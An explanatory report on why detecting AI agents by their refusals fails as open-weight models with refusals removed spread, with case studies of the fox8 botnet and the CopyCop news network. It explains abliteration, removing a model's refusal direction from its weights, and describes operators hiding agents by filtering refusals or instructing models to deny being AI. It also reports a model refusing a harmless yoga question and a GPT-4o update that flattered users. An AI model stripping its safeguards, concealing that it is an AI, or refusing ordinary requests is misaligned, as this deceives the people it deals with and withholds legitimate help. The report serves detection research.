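# Why detecting AI agents by their refusals fails as refusal-free open models spread

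## How people and websites tell humans from AI agents

Human verification means checking whether a website visitor, the author of a post or the other party in a chat is a person or a program. Websites have needed it since the late 1990s because bots register accounts in bulk, buy up concert tickets and fill comment sections with spam. Language models have made the job harder, since a program that uses one can write fluent prose and navigate an ordinary web page. In a survey of 503 British adults for *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, 62.6% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI.

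Developers train most language models to refuse certain requests, and many to admit to being an AI, which gives people a new way to detect AI agents. A suspicious person can make such a request, or just ask whether they are talking to an AI, and look for the trained response. This works as long as the model still has its training and nobody has instructed it to hide that it is an AI. Anyone can now get models without this training, and people who want to hide that they are using an agent have the most reason to choose them.

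### Models, agents and refusals

A large language model is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to perform language tasks, such as writing, translating or summarising. On its own it only produces text. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as posting, browsing or filling in forms. It does this "with little to no human oversight", in the words of the glossary to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A person or group, called the operator, still chooses the agent's model, writes its instructions and starts it.

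Before releasing a model, developers usually give it safety training, which is further training to reduce harmful behaviour. This often includes training the model to refuse unsafe requests, as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes. A refusal is a trained response in which the model declines a request that its developer disallows. The guidelines for recognising refusals in *Refusal Steering* (2025) list a clear rejection, a mention of policies or safety guidelines, and an apology as signs of an explicit refusal. People seldom apologise and cite a policy when they turn down a request, so a refusal can reveal an agent. However, the guidelines also count evasion as refusal, and a model that changes the subject looks much more like a person who would rather not answer.

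A model that refuses to write an insult could write a good one, but its training prevents it. If an operator removes that training, people and websites can no longer detect the model by its refusals, and it can still write and browse much as before.

### Who controls the model

Whether an agent's operator can remove the model's refusals depends largely on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or another provider, and the agent sends it requests over the internet. The provider can watch the traffic, cut off a customer, and change or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from April 2025, when OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o and then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged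 self-harm.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run privately and alter, because its weights, the numbers that determine its output, are public. OpenAI has released one, gpt-oss-120b, and Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads of it a month from a single website. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that once the weights are out, developers cannot monitor how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. One of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, develops open-weight models itself. An operator with the weights can also remove the refusals by retraining the model or editing its weights directly, or can download a copy that someone else has already altered. The result is a refusal-free model, one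 that seldom or never refuses.

An operator who uses an open-weight model gives up some quality, but not much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. Tse and colleagues write that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which keeps them out of reach of many would-be abusers. That matters less here than it does for cyberattacks, for example, because an agent that posts comments or fills in forms hardly needs the largest model.

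Hosted models can also pass as human, because the operator still writes their instructions. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then picked which one they thought was the person. They picked the hosted model GPT-4.5 36% of the time when it was told only to pass as human, and 73% of the time when it was also told to play an introverted young person who uses slang. The provider of a hosted model can in principle notice such instructions and intervene, but nobody can do that for a model running on the operator's own machine.

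### Four kinds of test

A safety-behaviour test identifies an AI agent by what its safety training makes it do. For example, someone who suspects that a chat partner is a bot might ask it to say something offensive and see whether it politely refuses. Asking "are you a bot?" is also a safety-behaviour test, since an honest answer depends on training too.

Websites used to ask visitors to retype distorted letters. This is a capability test, a task that people can do and machines are expected to fail. According to notes from Rutgers University, the search engine AltaVista used such a puzzle in 1997 against spammers who were submitting web addresses automatically. Such puzzles later became known as CAPTCHAs.

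Any program can tick the "I'm not a robot" checkbox, so Google's software looks at how smoothly the mouse moves and when and where the visitor clicks, along with other clues such as cookies and their network address. This is mainly a process test, which examines how someone does a task, regardless of the answer.

A credential test requires something issued or scarce. The most familiar one is the code a website texts to a phone number. Other tests use identity documents, payments, or the iris scans that the company Tools for Humanity offers as proof that someone is human.

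These tests differ in what an operator needs to get past them. A capability test works until models learn the task, and a process test works until programs can imitate human movement well enough. To get past a credential test, the operator has to pay for each new account. An operator can get past a safety-behaviour test by switching to another model, or in some cases just by writing another instruction, without any technical progress or payment per account.

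Commercial systems combine several kinds of clue into one score. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) lists the usual ones as the visitor's requests, the visitor's interaction with the page, and the browser's fingerprint, which is the mix of technical traits that distinguishes it from other browsers. Fingerprints fit none of the four kinds because they concern the visitor's software and connection. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle (2026) sent six AI agents to websites set up to record them. Some of the agents got past every anti-bot product in the study, but network and browser fingerprints still distinguished all six from human visitors.

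When security companies speak of "behavioural detection", they mostly mean process tests. Cloudflare, which screens traffic for websites, describes in *Introducing Precursor* a system that records the timing and rhythm of a visitor's typing over a whole session. Akamai, which sells similar services, analyses sequences of mouse events much as a language model analyses sequences of words. TechTarget's list of what behavioural systems measure includes typing patterns, mouse movements and touchscreen gestures. A refusal is also behaviour in the ordinary sense, but none of these measurements would detect one. An agent can type and move the mouse like a person or like a machine whether or not its model refuses requests, so evidence about one sort of test tells us little about the other.

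### Detection rates, false positives and base rates

A test's detection rate is the share of AI agents that it flags. A false positive is a human whom the test flags as an AI agent, and the false positive rate is the share of humans that it flags.

A high detection rate is only informative alongside the false positive rate. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on equal numbers of humans, ordinary bots and AI agents. One detector, which used only a measure of how straight the cursor moves, caught every agent because it labelled every visitor an agent, so only a third of its labels were correct.

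The third quantity is the base rate, the share of all accounts that are AI agents. People tend to forget base rates, as Stefan Axelsson pointed out about computer security in 2000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats his example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. If 10,000 people take the test, about 100 healthy people test positive, along with the one who is ill, so someone who tests positive has less than a 1% chance of having the disease. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that forgetting the base rate was still a common mistake among people who build systems to detect intruders.

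### What happens when agents change models

The detection rate of refusal tests also depends on which models the operators use. Suppose a website has 1,000 AI accounts and 10,000 human ones. It uses a safety-behaviour test that catches 80% of the agents on refusing models and none of those on refusal-free models. The test also wrongly flags 3% of the humans, since people decline offensive requests too. These figures are illustrative, chosen to show how the results change when only the mix of models changes.

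| | 90% of agents run refusing models | 20% of agents run refusing models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on refusing models | 900 | 200 |
| Agents caught | 720 | 160 |
| Humans wrongly flagged | 300 | 300 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are AI | 71% | 35% |
| Agents missed | 280 | 840 |
| Refusal-free agents among those missed | 100 | 800 |

In general, let *A* be the number of agents, *H* the number of humans, *r* the share of agents on refusing models, *d* the detection rate on those models and *f* the false positive rate. Then:

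share of flagged accounts that are AI = (*A* × *r* × *d*) / (*A* × *r* × *d* + *H* × *f*)

The detection rate over all agents is *r* × *d*, which falls from 72% to 16% in the example. The number of humans wrongly flagged does not depend on *r*, so the website still wrongly flags 300 people while catching fewer agents. Humans become the majority of flagged accounts once *r* drops below (*H* × *f*) / (*A* × *d*), here 37.5%. If there were 100 agents among the 10,000 humans, only 19% of flagged accounts would be AI, even with nine in ten agents using refusing models.

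The website's administrators would also have trouble noticing the change, because they see only the number of flags, which falls from 1,020 to 460. The same fall would occur if the models had stayed the same and the number of agents had dropped from 1,000 to about 220, and administrators who hope for fewer agents might well prefer that explanation.

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), the nearest thing to a large field trial, suggests that the example's rates of 80% and 3% are generous, at least for untrained people. In its online game, players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. In about 32,000 chats, players asked for things that AI models usually refuse, such as offensive language or help with something illegal. Those players identified 64.9% of the bots, compared with 60% in the game as a whole. They recognised 74.8%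 of the humans, so they mistook about a quarter of the real people for bots. With those two rates in the example, only about 20% of flagged accounts would be AI, even before any change of models.

The comparison is rough because players judged the whole chat rather than just the answer to one request, they expected a bot about half the time, and some humans imitated bots for fun. A website that counted only explicit refusals would probably flag far fewer people, but it would also miss the agents that dodge the question.

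### Which agents go undetected

The agents that a refusal test misses are unrepresentative of agents as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and that highly motivated malicious actors are the concern. Similarly, a refusal test is likely to catch an operator who takes the most convenient model without thinking about refusals, but not one who chose a model to avoid detection. In the example, every agent caught runs a refusing model, whatever the mix, while refusal-free agents rise from 36% to 95% of those missed.

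Some operators whose agents pass the test never meant to hide anything. They may have picked an open-weight model to keep private data on their own machines, and Tse and colleagues point out that retraining a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its safeguards. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of bad intent. But agents whose operators are deliberately evading detection will still be overrepresented among those that pass, so the agents that are caught are a poor guide to what the rest are doing, which models they use or how many there are. Suppose a website's test caught 80% of agents in trials on models that refuse. If the test then catches 160 agents on the site, the website might divide by 0.8 and conclude that it has 200, when it actually has 1,000.

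## Open models with their refusals removed

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the control over users that the provider of a hosted model has. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists refusal training among the safeguards that remain. But the effects of that training are stored in the public weights, so anyone who can change the weights can undo it.

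People first removed refusals from open models by retraining them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that stripped most of the protections from a large model in 2024 for less than $200. That same year, researchers found a cheaper method, now known as abliteration, which removes refusals by editing the model's weights directly.

### A single direction

Abliteration grew out of a discovery about how models refuse. At each step of processing text, a model's internal activity is a list of thousands of numbers. The list can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the difference between two lists is a direction in that space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models. They compared each model's average activity on harmful and harmless requests and found one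 direction that largely determined whether it refused.

When Arditi and colleagues erased this direction from a model's activity, the model answered harmful requests that it had refused before. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests too. One model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that it could not help because yoga can be dangerous. The second test matters because damage from erasing part of a model's activity could explain why it stopped refusing, but not why adding the direction makes it refuse. Arditi and colleagues then showed that a permanent edit to the weights has the same effect as erasing the direction while the model runs.

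A model can lose its refusals this way and keep its abilities because what it knows and how well it writes depend mostly on other parts of its activity. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) notes that later research suggests models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. An abliterated model may therefore still recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

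Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". A person who suspects a bot looks for much the same phrases, so a fall in this count is close to a direct measure of how much worse a refusal test would do. The count is less informative about the other common safety-behaviour test, asking "are you a bot?", because admitting to being an AI is a separate behaviour that may remain after abliteration. The operator can still instruct the model not to admit it.

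The edit's effect varied with the model and its instructions. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the three edited Qwen models complied with 78% to 84%. The largest Llama 2 model complied with only 4% when it ran with its developer's default instructions, which include safety guidelines, and with 63% when it ran without them. The 63% figure is more relevant to agents, because an agent's operator writes the instructions, though the 4% figure might be more relevant to someone using a finished product.

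### How many there are

The number of abliterated models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, grew from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a story from the American broadcaster NPR. By then, free tools had automated abliteration, in some cases cutting it to a few minutes. By September, Guézennec (2026), in *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, counted 8,159 models on the site that carried the word "abliterated".

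One online catalogue lists more than 15,000 models with their refusals removed, from over 3,600 authors. The count includes repackaged copies and compressed versions of the same model, so the number of distinct models must be smaller, probably much smaller. In *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, a hobbyist's comparison of 23 variants of one small Google model, two variants published by different people had exactly the same weights, and another two were almost the same.

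Sokhansanj's study is the best source on who publishes these models and how often people download them. It covers 8,608 Hugging Face repositories (pages that hold a model's files) up to September 2025. More than half contained files in a format designed for home computers, and a single account hosted 1,593 of the repositories. The search terms included "roleplay", so the count probably includes some models made for interactive fiction that still refuse many requests.

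Together the repositories had about 43 million recorded downloads. One popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38 million on its own, and the repositories made up less than half a percent of the models on Hugging Face. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person may download the same model again for every new machine. But the total leaves out about a tenth of the repositories, for which the site gave no download figures. Five accounts supplied 61% of the recorded downloads, so casual users would notice if the site removed those accounts.

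It has shown little sign of doing so. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face prohibits models designed for breaking into computers, and that in October 2026 it removed one whose name advertised that purpose. Other models by the same creator stayed up. In any case, an operator needs only one model and can keep using a downloaded copy after the original is removed.

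Some operators can now use a refusal-free model without downloading it or owning the hardware to run it. In October 2025 Sokhansanj looked through 529 models on a large service that resells access to hosted models, and found one that was uncensored. Since September 2026 a company has sold access to refusal-free models on its own servers for $20 a month (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*). The company could monitor what its customers do with the models, as any provider can, but it has little commercial reason to turn away people who want a model that never refuses.

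### How often they still refuse

"Refusal-free" is a slight exaggeration. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and, for comparison, five unmodified ones. The requests covered topics such as fraud, election disinformation and evading regulations, and nearly all were asked plainly, with no attempt to trick the model. Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to classify whether each answer complied at least partly, and its classifications matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7% of a sample of 300 answers.

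The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. One of the five unmodified models, a small DeepSeek model, complied with 39%. Size made no clear difference among the modified models. Some with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run at home, complied as often as others with 70 billion.

Compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75% for harmful instructions, such as writing a phishing message, but it rose least for requests that involved bias and stereotypes. That is inconvenient for operators, because an offensive remark about some group of people is one of the first things a suspicious chat partner might ask for.

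In the previous section's example, the website's test caught 80% of agents running refusing models and none running refusal-free ones. Sokhansanj's averages are close to the first figure but suggest that the second was too low. If the test catches 20% of refusal-free agents, and only a fifth of all agents run refusing models, the website catches 320 of its 1,000 agents instead of 160, and 52% of the accounts it flags are AI instead of 35%. It still misses about two thirds of the agents and flags nearly as many humans as agents.

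Even this is probably too favourable to the website, because operators do not pick models at random. The most compliant model in the study answered nearly every request, and creators advertise how rarely their models refuse. Stokel-Walker mentions a modified version of GLM-5.3, a large model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. In tests by the modified version's creator, it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

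GLM-5.3 needed little alteration to begin with. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own hosted models. These tests concerned cyberattacks, and a model that helps with those might still refuse to write a crude insult, but the results show that developers of open-weight models differ in how much refusal they train in.

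### Whether newer models resist removal

If refusals were harder to remove from newer open models, refusal tests might work better again as operators upgraded. The developer of a recent removal method had reported that older, direction-based methods increasingly fail on the latest models. Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer releases, two from the Qwen family and one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small. Young edited every model with several direction-based methods and with the recent one, allowed each method about the same amount of searching, and counted how many of 972 harmful requests the edited models still refused.

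Refusals were not uniformly harder to remove from newer releases. After direction-based removal, the newer release refused anywhere from 1 percentage point less to 37 points more than its predecessor, and after the recent method, from 26 points less to 34 points more. Only one increase, for the direction-based methods on OLMo, clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. The newer Gemma model's apparent advantage in resisting direction-based removal came from a set of requests for malicious code, which someone testing a chat partner is unlikely to make. On the public sets of requests, the older model resisted it better.

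The comparison is limited because Young ran the recent method only once on each model, and nobody has checked the automatic judge against human judgement on edited models. The search was also capped, so a longer one might remove refusals that survived here. But even a clear trend towards resistance would do little for refusal tests, because an operator can choose whichever capable model's refusals are easiest to remove, and the older releases remain available.

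Developers can also train a model to withstand the removal of its refusals. One method interferes with the refusals during training, so that the model learns to refuse anyway. In one result that Young reviews, this kind of training cut an attack's success rate on a small Llama model from 53% to 10%. Another study found that defences designed to prevent retraining did much worse against a strong form of abliteration, which succeeded 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 99% without a defence. Young points out that claims that such protections last are easy to overstate, because small changes to the attack can reverse them.

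Some protections would make models safer without making agents easier to detect. One defence in Young's review, designed on the assumption that people will remove the refusals, is to train the model to give false answers to dangerous questions. Developers can also leave dangerous material, such as material on biological weapons, out of the training data. In both cases, a model with its refusals removed may be less useful to a terrorist, but it does not refuse, so it passes a refusal test just as easily.

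### What removal costs

Removing refusals appears to do little harm to a model's other abilities, so loss of quality probably wouldn't deter an operator. Arditi and colleagues reported only minimal effects on other abilities. Sokhansanj found that 2.6% of the modified models' answers were nonsense and another 0.6% were errors, while the unmodified models produced neither. One blogger compared an abliterated Qwen model, which had about 216,000 downloads, with the original. Its score on a broad exam of academic knowledge fell only from 84.4% to 83.8%, but its score on questions about popular misconceptions fell further, from 40.3% to 34.5%. People hold those misconceptions too, so the lower score would hardly help anyone spot the model.

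Abliteration also adds little ability. In one study that Young cites, it raised the share of unsafe requests a model complied with from 10% to 47%, but raised the model's score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. This limits its use to a would-be hacker, but not to an operator who wants plausible comments, because the model could already write those.

The side effects may go beyond test scores. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models, one Gemma and one Qwen, with their abliterated versions. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall over the following week. All four worked from identical briefings for 18 weeks and made each prediction five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models refused none of theirs, so any difference between the original and abliterated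 versions must have been a side effect.

Both abliterated models predicted a rise more often than the originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Each model also had to write a sentence arguing against its own decision. The abliterated versions wrote longer sentences with fewer words of doubt, such as "risk" and "uncertainty", but more concessions that began with words like "although". Abliteration slightly lowered Gemma's stated confidence and raised Qwen's. None of these changes made the models better or worse at picking shares, since no model showed any skill at it.

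Differences between a model and its altered copy may come from careless packaging rather than from the missing refusals. Fafuła had to discard a first run because the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated file that garbled its instructions. A striking result from an earlier pilot disappeared when the two versions ran in the same numerical format.

### Side effects as a new way to detect agents

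The changes Fafuła found in abliterated models' ordinary behaviour are too small for a test to rely on instead of refusals. Suppose an original model predicts a rise half the time and its abliterated version does so 62% of the time. To tell them apart with a false positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, a tester would need about 100 independent predictions from the same account. Few accounts leave a record of that many comparable decisions, and the tester would also have to know which original model to compare them with.

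A website also has to distinguish agents from people, and an abliterated model may not write any less like a person than its original does. Some people are optimistic and wordy and seldom express doubt. The shift in confidence is not a general sign of abliteration, because it goes in opposite directions in the two models. Operators can also change an agent's tone by instructing it to write differently, or train an open model to evade a particular detector.

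A more promising possibility is to treat compliance itself as suspicious. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that some abliterated models have a "bubbly persona" and praise the user's idea of building a bomb. Most people who heard that idea from a stranger would ask what the stranger was talking about, make a joke or stop replying. An agent that cheerfully writes three paragraphs on any topic, however vile, might therefore reveal that it is an AI.

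Testing whether an agent answers strange requests would catch careless operators, much as refusal tests do now. It would also have the same weakness, because the result depends on the agent's instructions as well as its model. The test would miss agents that post comments but never reply to anyone.

### How far behind open models are

The best open-weight models are now roughly three to seven months behind the best hosted ones, depending on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at 93 days on 3 December 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a wider gap for hacking, at six to seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight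 model from June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

These figures describe the largest open models, and the typical refusal-free model is far smaller. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion parameters. A model that size fits on the graphics card of a good gaming computer, but it is much less capable than the leading models. Refusal-free versions of the large models also exist, including versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1, but running them takes expensive hardware or a rented server.

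Even the wider gap probably matters little for posting and chatting. GPT-4.5, the hosted model that passed as human in Jones and Bergen's trial, came out in early 2025, and the best open models have since overtaken it in general ability. Writing a short comment on a news story is easier than passing that trial. Mozilla concludes that both open and hosted models can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and filling in a form takes a few minutes.

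The gap matters more when an agent has to keep a false identity consistent over weeks or navigate unfamiliar pages full of images and pop-ups. A small model will make more mistakes at these tasks, and some will look odd to a human reader. But small models are cheaper to run, which matters to an operator who wants thousands of agents at once. A website facing such an operator might do better to look for contradictions and repeated mistakes across accounts than for refusals.

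### Available models and models in use

The formula in the previous section depends on *r*, the share of agents that run refusing models. We cannot calculate *r* from the number of refusal-free models or their downloads, because many people download these models for harmless reasons, such as security research, fiction or curiosity, and many users never connect them to anything that posts or browses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular removal tool, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine".

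Evidence of use by bad actors is mostly anecdotal, because nobody can monitor a model that runs on a private computer. Michigan Public describes a cybercrime forum where one user wanted an AI model for scam calls and another referred them to a tool that removes refusals. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. The evidence is firmer for CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites that used uncensored models to write its articles. For most other networks, outsiders do not know which model wrote the text.

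There is also little public evidence so far of the serious attacks that people feared. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that more than a month after Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had seen no serious attacks publicly attributed to the model. This is some reason to doubt that availability quickly leads to harm. It is weaker evidence about fake accounts, because victims of serious cyberattacks usually investigate them, while hardly anyone investigates which model wrote a comment.

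## Fake accounts and news sites exposed by refusal messages

Most of what outsiders know about the models behind fake accounts and news sites comes from operators' mistakes. A program that publishes whatever a model returns will probably publish a refusal eventually. In 2023 anyone could look for accounts run this way by searching for the stock phrases ChatGPT used to decline requests. Such a search tests the model's safety behaviour without the tester having to prompt it, because the operator's own instructions provoke the refusal.

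### The fox8 botnet

The best-documented case is fox8, a botnet (a group of automated accounts under common control) on Twitter. Yang and Menczer (2023) describe it in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. They found it by searching for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. They took the idea from two Twitter users. Between October 2022 and late April 2023, 9,112 accounts posted the phrase in 12,226 tweets.

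Most of those accounts probably belonged to people. Yang and Menczer checked 100 of them by hand and judged that 76 were humans who had posted or retweeted something ChatGPT wrote. The other 24 looked like bots, though even those were hard to confirm. Using the phrase alone to identify bots would therefore have been wrong about three times out of four.

During this check, Yang and Menczer noticed that some of the likely bots kept linking to the same three websites. One was fox8.news, which was unrelated to the real news site fox8.com. They selected every account in the search results that linked to any of the three, which gave them the 1,140 accounts they named fox8.

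The accounts had much else in common. Each followed about 13 of the others on average, and any two were more than ten times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts from the rest of the search results. Many posted stolen selfies, and most of their favourite hashtags were about cryptocurrency. Someone registered all three websites within two days in February 2023, and pop-ups on them urged visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer suspect that a simple program decided when each account would post, reply or retweet, and that ChatGPT only supplied the text. If so, the bots were not full AI agents, but an agent that posted its model's refusals would reveal itself in the same way.

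The refusals revealed the botnet, but the shared links distinguished its accounts from human ones. If the sample of 100 was representative, the search results contained about 2,200 likely bots. Roughly a thousand of those had no link to the three websites and stayed unidentified.

### What the accounts gave away

Among the fox8 accounts' recent tweets, Yang and Menczer found 1,205 that revealed an AI had written them. About 85% were refusals of disallowed requests, mostly for harmful or hateful content. Such requests are the most likely to be refused, so their share doesn't show that the operator mostly wanted abusive content. In another 12%, the model explained that it could not do something, such as browse Twitter. A few were friendly messages in which the model mentioned being an AI.

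A refusal-free model would have prevented most of these tweets but not necessarily all, because it may still reply that it cannot open a link.

The search could find only accounts that had posted at least one revealing tweet, and it found hardly more than one such tweet per account. If these tweets were common, many accounts would have posted several, so the low average suggests that most accounts never posted any. If all the botnet's accounts were equally likely to post one, the fox8 figures would imply that about nine in ten never did. That estimate is crude, since some accounts may have had much riskier instructions than others, but it suggests that the search missed a large part of the botnet.

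### Text detectors on the same accounts

Yang and Menczer then tried three tools that do not depend on refusals. The first, Botometer, scores Twitter accounts from 0 to 5 on how much they resemble bots, using more than 1,000 features of their profiles, posts and contacts. It caught almost none of the fox8 accounts with a cut-off of 2.5. Its developers had trained it on bots from before ChatGPT came out, which behaved less like people.

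The second was GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It gave nearly everything a probability close to zero, including the tweets with text identifying them as AI-written. OpenAI's detector did better. It gave the refusals high scores, but its scores for the other tweets ranged across the whole scale.

Averaging the OpenAI detector's scores over all of an account's tweets gave a more useful result. The bots averaged 57.7 and a comparison group of 1,140 humans averaged 48.6. With the best cut-off, the F1 score was 0.84. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bots caught with the share of flags that are correct.)

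This success did not carry over to ordinary Twitter accounts. Yang and Menczer applied the same cut-off to 1,986 random accounts, and it flagged 815 as bots. Only a few of the 250 highest-scoring accounts looked suspicious when they examined them. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave both "thank you" and "amen" more than 60 points. Half the accounts in the comparison set had been bots, but bots of this kind were still rare on Twitter, so most of the accounts flagged by even a somewhat better detector would have been false positives.

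### Filters and open models

Yang and Menczer called fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg", because other operators might be more careful. They warned that operators could use a basic keyword filter to remove revealing messages before posting. They also expected operators to be tempted to use models without safeguards as open models improved.

Switching to a refusal-free model lowers *r*, the share of agents on refusing models. Filtering out refusals before they are posted instead lowers *d*, the detection rate on those models, so the operator can keep using ChatGPT. Searches for refusals would have become less useful even if nobody had released an open-weight model. Nobody notices when a filter blocks a tweet, though in a live chat the other person may notice a missing reply.

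Yang and Menczer proposed searching for other phrases, such as "I'm sorry, I cannot generate". That helps against an operator who filters only the best-known wording. Researchers also needed Twitter's data, and the company suspended their free access in 2023.

### From error messages to text classifiers

News websites offer investigators more text than Twitter accounts do. In May 2023 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, listed 49 AI-written news sites, all of which had published chatbot error messages. By March 2026 it had identified 3,006 "AI content farms", more than twice as many as a year earlier, and was finding another 300 to 500 a month (NewsGuard, 2026).

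NewsGuard now starts with a Pangram Labs classifier that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. Analysts then review the results and remove false positives. To count as a content farm, a site must publish a substantial amount of AI-written material, fail to disclose this clearly, and look to an average reader as if people wrote it.

NewsGuard's announcement gives no count of error messages on the 3,006 sites, so its figures don't establish that these messages disappeared and forced NewsGuard to change its method. Every site on the 2023 list had published an error message, probably because analysts relied on those messages as the clearest proof they could get when compiling the list. Other AI-written news sites at the time may not have published one. The two totals also don't measure how much better the new method is, because the number of such sites grew as well.

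The change does show that an organisation no longer needs to spot an obvious mistake on each of these sites to find thousands of them. In principle, a classifier can flag a site that uses a refusal-free model as readily as one that uses ChatGPT. The task is also easier than detection in the fox8 study, because articles are longer than tweets and a site may publish dozens a day.

How well it does this job is harder to judge, because NewsGuard's announcement, which advertises a product, gives neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) notes that trained classifiers often do much worse on models, subjects and languages that were missing from their training data. Text from an unusual modified model might therefore get past a classifier for reasons unrelated to refusals.

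Investigators outside NewsGuard have also used classifiers to expose a site. Tom's Hardware describes a news site called The Wire by Acutus, which used bots to interview people under invented reporters' names. The head of an AI safety nonprofit became suspicious after running one of its emails through a detector. A scan of the site's 94 articles classed 69% as entirely machine-written and another 28% as partly machine-written. The site's publicly readable code confirmed this by exposing the whole production system.

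### CopyCop moves away from OpenAI

NewsGuard linked 358 of the content farms it tracks to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose network of websites is also known as CopyCop. The network takes articles from real news outlets, uses a model to rewrite them with a political slant, and publishes them on sites that pose as local newspapers. It used hosted models at first and open-weight models later, so it is the most useful case for seeing what changes when an operator switches.

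*Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), a report by the security company Recorded Future, describes a network of twelve websites that had published more than 19,000 articles by March 2024, in many cases one an hour. Some articles contained the phrase "an AI language model". On one site, more than 90 articles still included the operator's instruction to take a conservative stance against the policies of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Recorded Future judged from these and other markers that the network was very likely using OpenAI's models.

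A leftover instruction, unlike a refusal, shows that the model did what the operator asked. It appears in the finished article because the operator forgot to delete it. One article ended with a note that the model had used a conservative tone "as requested by the user". OpenAI's models evidently did much of this work without refusing, so a search for refusals alone would have missed most of the evidence.

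The operators did not become much more careful at first. By June 2024 they had set up 120 new websites with more than 1,000 invented journalists, and Recorded Future (2024) found model-generated text even in the headlines.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that the CopyCop network had created more than 300 websites in 2025 by September. Its operators had changed models and were "very likely" using uncensored ones on their own servers. *The Washington Post* and the US Treasury had already reported that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, helped pay for those servers.

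Much of the remaining evidence comes from John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely runs the websites. At a discussion there in January 2025, he complained that Western models had a Western bias. He said he had asked TASS, a Russian state news agency, for articles to retrain them on, and mentioned an uncensored version of Meta's Llama. In a French television interview that June, he showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models on a user's own computer. Investigators also found a login page for a private chatbot interface at a web address connected to him.

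Together these clues make a good case that Dougan ran his own models, but the evidence for which models he ran is weaker. In an article from February 2025, the model's output gave its knowledge cut-off as January 2023. Recorded Future took Llama 3.1 as the closest match and then named the two most popular uncensored versions on the main download sites, Dolphin and Lexi. But models often get their own cut-off dates wrong, as Recorded Future acknowledges, and popularity is a poor guide to what one operator chose. Icard and colleagues also point out that both versions derive from Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. Recorded Future calls the use of these models "likely" in its key findings but only "potentially" the case where it sets out the evidence.

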